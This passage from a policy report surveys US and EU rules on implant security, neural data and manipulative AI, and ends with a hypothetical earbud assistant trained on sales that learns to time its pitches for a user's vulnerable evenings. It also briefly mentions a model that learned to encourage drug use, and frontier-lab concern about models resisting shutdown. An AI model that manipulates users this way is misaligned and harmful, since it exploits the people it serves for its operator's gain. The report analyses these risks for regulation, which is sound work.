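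Of the six scenarios in the table, the AI-assisted attack on one implant is the most likely to change grade soon. Its grade would change if just one published test showed an AI model finding a flaw in a real implant and helping researchers exploit it. Changing the grade for an attack on every unit would take much more evidence, including proof that the same commands could reach patients in different places and get past the limits in their devices.

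## Laws, standards and company rules that apply

No law specifically addresses hidden control of people. Separate laws cover device security, the data devices collect, and what AI systems may do to their users. The rules are strictest for medical implants and much weaker for talking earbuds, although far more people are likely to wear the earbuds.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. Breaking a statute can lead to a fine or keep a product off the market. Guidance explains how a regulator reads a statute, and companies can usually choose another way to comply. AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them.

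### Medical devices in the United States

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the main US law on food, drugs and medical devices. Until then, as Schroder and colleagues point out, the FDA's cybersecurity advice to manufacturers was not binding. Since March 2023, a company that applies to sell a "cyber device" has had to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, including flaws that outsiders report;
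- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and the systems around it are secure;
- release updates on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws, and as soon as possible for critical ones;
- list the device's software components, including free and off-the-shelf ones.

The last duty would have helped with the Log4j flaw, because a manufacturer or hospital with such a list can look up which devices contain a faulty part.

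A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker might exploit. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device counts as able to connect to the internet if it has a Bluetooth radio, a USB port or, for an implant, a magnetic link to a clinic's programmer, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online. Almost every modern pacemaker, insulin pump and brain stimulator should therefore count as a cyber device.

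The statute sets the aims and leaves most of the technical detail to the guidance, where "should" marks an FDA recommendation, not a requirement. The agency recommends that an implant check the identity of anything that sends it a command, reject recorded commands that are replayed, and install only updates cryptographically signed by the manufacturer. It singles out the link between a programmer and a neurostimulator, and the link between a glucose sensor and an automated insulin pump. It suggests also requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, where a forged command could hurt someone. It warns against using a device's serial number as a secret key, which is sensible advice given Radcliffe's 2011 attack on an insulin pump.

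Manufacturers can't safely ignore these recommendations, because the FDA can refuse to let a device onto the market if its security is inadequate. The guidance gives the example of a nursing-station alarm that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the company could not supply convincing test data, the FDA would probably reject the alarm.

Older devices are the largest gap. Section 524B applies when a company submits an application, so a pacemaker that the FDA approved in 2015 can stay in use without meeting it. The section applies to such a model only if the manufacturer later needs permission to change it. Even then, a change of material or sterilisation method requires much less security paperwork than a new wireless feature.

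The statute also does not cover experimental implants. It names five kinds of application, all for selling a device, and omits the exemption that lets a company test an unapproved device on people. The guidance makes recommendations for such trials, and the FDA can block any it considers unsafe. But volunteers in trials like Neuralink's, who have some of the most capable brain implants in the world, lack the specific legal protection that insulin pump buyers have.

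The FDA enforces these rules mainly by withholding approval, which rarely makes news. The Justice Department can act more publicly under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that cheat the federal government. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, discusses the Act's use alongside section 524B. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws. Illumina did not admit liability, and the government did not have to show that anyone had exploited the flaws. The same argument could apply to companies that make implants such as pacemakers, many of which are paid for by Medicare, the federal health programme for older people.

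### Europe's rules, and the gap for wearables

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software, including its information security, to the state of the art and to set out measures against unauthorised access. Government-approved private organisations check the riskier devices before sale. Schroder and colleagues note that the EU puts medical brain-computer interfaces in its highest risk class, or in a lower one if they only monitor the body. The regulation is binding but general, and the technical detail is in non-binding guidance, as in the United States.

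The regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, including devices that send electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. Since 2022 the EU has put these in the highest risk class, so a company cannot avoid scrutiny by selling a brain stimulator as a concentration aid. The wording refers to electrical, magnetic and electromagnetic energy. Ultrasound is a pressure wave, so a consumer headset that used it to alter mood would appear to fall outside this provision unless its maker claimed a medical benefit. Such headsets do not exist yet, so the wording would be easier to fix now than after they go on sale.

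The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products that fall outside the medical device rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties, such as secure design and security updates throughout a stated support period, begin on 11 December 2027. Wearables that track health will face stricter checks than most consumer goods. Until that December, companies must follow older rules on radio equipment, which since August 2025 have required internet-connected wearables to protect networks and personal data.

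The United States has no equivalent. The FDA generally leaves low-risk "wellness" products alone, so regulation depends heavily on what a company says its product is for. A headset sold to treat anxiety is a medical device, while a very similar one sold to help people relax may not be. *The Legal Vacuum in Cognitive Privacy and Brain Data* adds that brain data from consumer BCIs is not clearly protected by HIPAA, the federal privacy law for health providers and insurers.

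The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve neural data. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC cannot directly regulate medical devices and has to judge practices case by case. The FTC usually acts after the harm has occurred, whereas the FDA can demand evidence of security before a product goes on sale.

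None of these security rules would stop a company from using its own product to influence the wearer, because an update that the company writes and signs will pass every check.

### How the rules compare with the Yale proposals

Schroder and colleagues studied threats to brain-computer interfaces and made recommendations for manufacturers and regulators. The table compares the main recommendations with the rules for medical devices.

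| Recommendation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised people can change settings | The FDA recommends this in detail | The law requires protection against unauthorised access, in general terms |
| The implant encrypts data that it sends out | The FDA recommends this | The law requires state-of-the-art security without naming encryption |
| The device checks each update before installing it | The law requires companies to offer updates; the FDA recommends signed ones | The law covers this only through its general security duties |
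| The patient can switch off network connections | No specific duty | No specific duty |

Schroder and colleagues at Yale largely agree with the FDA on authentication and updates. The main difference is that they want regulators to make these measures compulsory. Their paper says the FDA already "requires encryption for health data", but the current guidance only recommends it.

The Yale team and the FDA differ more over failed updates. The Yale team wants the implant to restore its old software when an update fails. The FDA advises against returning to old versions unless safety requires it, because an attacker could restore one with a known flaw. Both aims can be met if the manufacturer signs a special permission for each return to an older version, as the FDA's guidance suggests. The guidance also suggests that the device should record each return.

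Of the proposals, a switch that lets patients turn off their implant's network connection most directly addresses the fear of outside control. BCIs need the connection only to transfer data or change settings, so a patient could leave it off the rest of the time. Turning it off would also interrupt remote monitoring, and for some heart patients that interruption is more dangerous than hacking. The Yale team suggests operating the switch from a phone, but a hacked phone could turn the connection back on. A control that worked only when someone touched the skin over the implant would be harder to abuse from a distance.

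### Laws on neural data

Other rules cover what devices reveal about the brain. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It sets a common standard for national laws but, as Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) explains, it contains no enforceable prohibitions. It warns that employees may not feel free to refuse a device at work, and it emphasizes informed consent.

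Stanford Law School considers consent a weak safeguard when software guesses at mental states. Someone who lets a headband measure their "focus" cannot know what a better model might infer from the same recordings five years later.

Chile has gone further than any international body. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that the law especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a brain-wave headset from the American company Emotiv and sued the company over how it handled his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

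This is the best-known case of a court enforcing protection for brain data. But it concerned recordings a company had kept, and nobody alleged that the headset had changed what Girardi thought or did.

Five U.S. states have passed laws on neural data, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not signed it when that report was published. Most of the five laws add neural data to an existing list of sensitive information, such as genetic data, that companies must handle with extra care.

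| State | In force from | Part of the nervous system covered |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Central only |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body. A wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand could therefore count as collecting neural data in California but not in Connecticut.

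Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. California's law excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, according to *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025). The California law's extra protections for neural data apply only when a company uses the data to infer things about a person.

Vermont's law is among the stricter ones. The law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that the law applies to any company that handles sensitive data on at least 3,000 consumers a year, however little the company earns. The company needs clear consent and may use the data only as reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected them for. A firm that sells a headband for concentration training could not simply pass the recordings to advertisers. It is less clear whether the firm could train its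 own AI on them, and Cooley expects the attorney general and the courts to decide. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until mid-2029, companies will get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

Another Vermont bill would have prohibited electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decision-making without consent, but legislators removed that ban before passing the bill. The resulting law, Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), states that everyone has a right to protection from unauthorised "manipulation of an individual's brain activity". It provides no penalty for violating that right. Legislators asked an advisory council to propose further protections by 15 January 2027.

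Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the governor signed a law restricting employers' use of AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Because it also covers inferred emotions, the law may apply to ordinary cameras and microphones that the neural-data laws don't cover.

Congress has done less. The proposed MIND Act would order the FTC to study the risks and legal gaps and report within a year, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, but it would not regulate the devices. Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) says the bill would cover implants as well as wearable headbands, earbuds and wristbands. Three Democratic senators introduced it in September 2025, and it was still in committee in mid-2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027,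 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

No state appears to have announced a penalty under its neural-data law yet. This is unsurprising, since the oldest law is just over two years old and few people own the devices.

### Do people need new rights?

The people who campaigned for many of these laws believe brain data is fundamentally different from other personal information. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who led the Morningside Group and later co-founded the NeuroRights Foundation, told The Record that decoding the brain could mean "a wholesale elimination of privacy", because the brain produces all mental activity. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, the last of which would protect people from unwanted changes to their personality.

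Critics reply that most of this protection already exists. International human rights law protects freedom of thought absolutely, so governments may not violate it even in an emergency. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental as well as physical integrity. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that creating new rights could weaken existing ones by implying that they do not cover the mind, and that lawyers should work out what the existing rights require.

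The Chilean judgment partly supports each side. The court applied the new constitutional wording on brain activity, but it also found a violation of the older right to privacy, so Girardi might have won without the amendment. Bublitz's approach also has a practical weakness, because courts have rarely had to decide what would violate freedom of thought, even though the right has been absolute for decades. It therefore offers little guidance to a company designing a headset today.

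I think a more important criticism comes from Solove (2026), who argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that neural-data laws are necessary but far too narrow, because companies can learn so much about people's minds from other data. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* similarly asks whether mental privacy is separate from other kinds. Someone's voice, pulse and shopping history may reveal more about their mood than a cheap headset does. Rosenberg's imagined assistant needs no brain signals, so most of the state laws would not cover it.

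These are also laws about data, and changing brain activity is different from collecting data about it. Someone who broke into a stimulator and made its owner miserable would commit ordinary crimes, such as assault and unauthorised access to a computer. The Texas grand jury treated a flashing image as part of a weapon without needing a new neuroright. New rights would matter more where no crime is obvious, such as when a manufacturer quietly changes what a device does after its owner has agreed to it.

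### Rules on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal answer to the fear of AI control. Since February 2025 it has banned the sale and use of certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
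3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities caused by people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

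The second condition covers effects as well as aims, so a company cannot escape it just by saying that it meant no harm. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques during training without anyone intending it. One example of how this might happen is the small model that learned to encourage drug use because simulated users approved.

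The third and fourth conditions are much harder to prove. Experiments that measure average opinion usually cannot show which people would have decided differently without the chatbot. The harm must also be significant, although under the guidelines it can be psychological or financial as well as physical.

The guidelines' example of a BCI is a game controlled through a headset that detects brain activity. The ban could apply if AI secretly trained players' brains so that their signals revealed bank details or intimate information. The Commission does not object to BCIs in general if they are safe and respect privacy and autonomy. The Act's introductory text also protects lawful medical treatment, so a depression implant would remain legal even if the patient could not feel its pulses, as long as the patient had agreed to the treatment.

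The Act has separate duties for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code lists four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions both long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

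Google DeepMind's safety framework has a similar threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, where the expected harm is severe in scale. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold to the public, the company reviews whether it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. In April 2026 it also began tracking lower levels of capability in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

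The threshold is designed for misuse by people, not for an assistant that manipulates its users because training happened to reward manipulation. The framework's separate provisions for misaligned models focus on whether a model could resist its operators' attempts to direct it or shut it down.

OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of four dangers to measure before release, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability as a "medium" risk. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

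The experiments described earlier partly support this decision. Most of the measured effects were modest and faded with time, unlike those of a biological weapon. But persuasion is at least as measurable as the dangers OpenAI kept in its framework, and a small effect on hundreds of millions of users might be severe. The new arrangement also depends more on catching misuse after release. Because OpenAI signed the European code, it still has to assess the models it offers in the EU for harmful manipulation, even if its own framework doesn't cover it.

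No fine under the AI Act's manipulation ban appears to be public. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

### Testing the rules on a wearable assistant

Suppose a company sells earbuds with an AI assistant and earns a commission when users buy what it suggests. The assistant's training rewards conversations that end in a sale, though nobody tells it to manipulate anyone. It learns from one woman's voice and pulse that she spends more late in the evening after a bad day, so it saves its suggestions for those evenings. Everything it tells her about the products is true, but she spends €60 a month more than she otherwise would.

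| Rule | Would it apply? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Probably not at €60 a month; more likely if she ran up serious debts | National authorities |
| EU consumer law | Yes, if the company hides its commission; possibly, if it exploits her bad days | Consumer authorities and courts |
| EU data protection law | Yes, if she never validly agreed to this use of her pulse and mood | Data protection authorities |
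| US law on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, if the company hides its commission; otherwise uncertain | FTC |
| US state neural-data laws | No, unless the earbuds record nerve signals | Mostly state attorneys general |
| DeepMind's manipulation threshold | No, because the harm is far from severe in scale | The company itself |

Ordinary consumer law is more useful here than the AI Act because the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices do not require significant harm. The test is whether a company's conduct is likely to make consumers take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. The rules also forbid hidden advertising and the exploitation of a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment, although a bad day at work might not be serious enough.

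In the United States, the FTC would have a strong case if the assistant presented paid suggestions as neutral advice. If the company disclosed its commission, the agency would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh. The company would reply that the user could have avoided any injury by saying no.

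Regulators have punished manipulative design before. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Anyone who tried to cancel could see the obstacles and take a screenshot. If an AI assistant waited for an evening when a user was receptive, the user would have no visible evidence of manipulation, because they would see only a few reasonable suggestions.

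The woman would therefore be unlikely to detect the breach. An outside investigator could run the kind of comparison described earlier for detecting a nudge. If the assistant raises spending by an average of €5 a month across all users, and individual spending has a standard deviation of €200, the same formula gives a requirement of about 25,000 people in each group. Few consumer organisations could afford a study that large.

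However, the company would probably have run this comparison already to find out whether the assistant was worth its cost. Its records would show the extra sales and perhaps the time of day they happened. The breach would therefore most likely come out because a regulator demanded those records or an employee leaked them. But a regulator needs some reason to ask, and satisfied users may not complain much.

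Companies' promises can help if they are specific. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it said the ads would not influence the chatbot's answers. Users can't easily check this, but if a company breaks such a promise, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive, which is easier than proving that a well-timed suggestion was unfair.

A careful company could avoid almost all these rules. It could disclose the commission, get clear consent to analyse voices and pulses, keep every statement accurate, and still let the assistant choose the moment when each user was least likely to refuse. This practice would probably be legal in the United States, and in the EU unless a court decided that the timing alone was unfair. Rosenberg's proposed ban on persuasive control loops would cover it, and so might a duty of loyalty if legislators extended that duty from brain-linked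 AI to ordinary assistants. Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted either rule.
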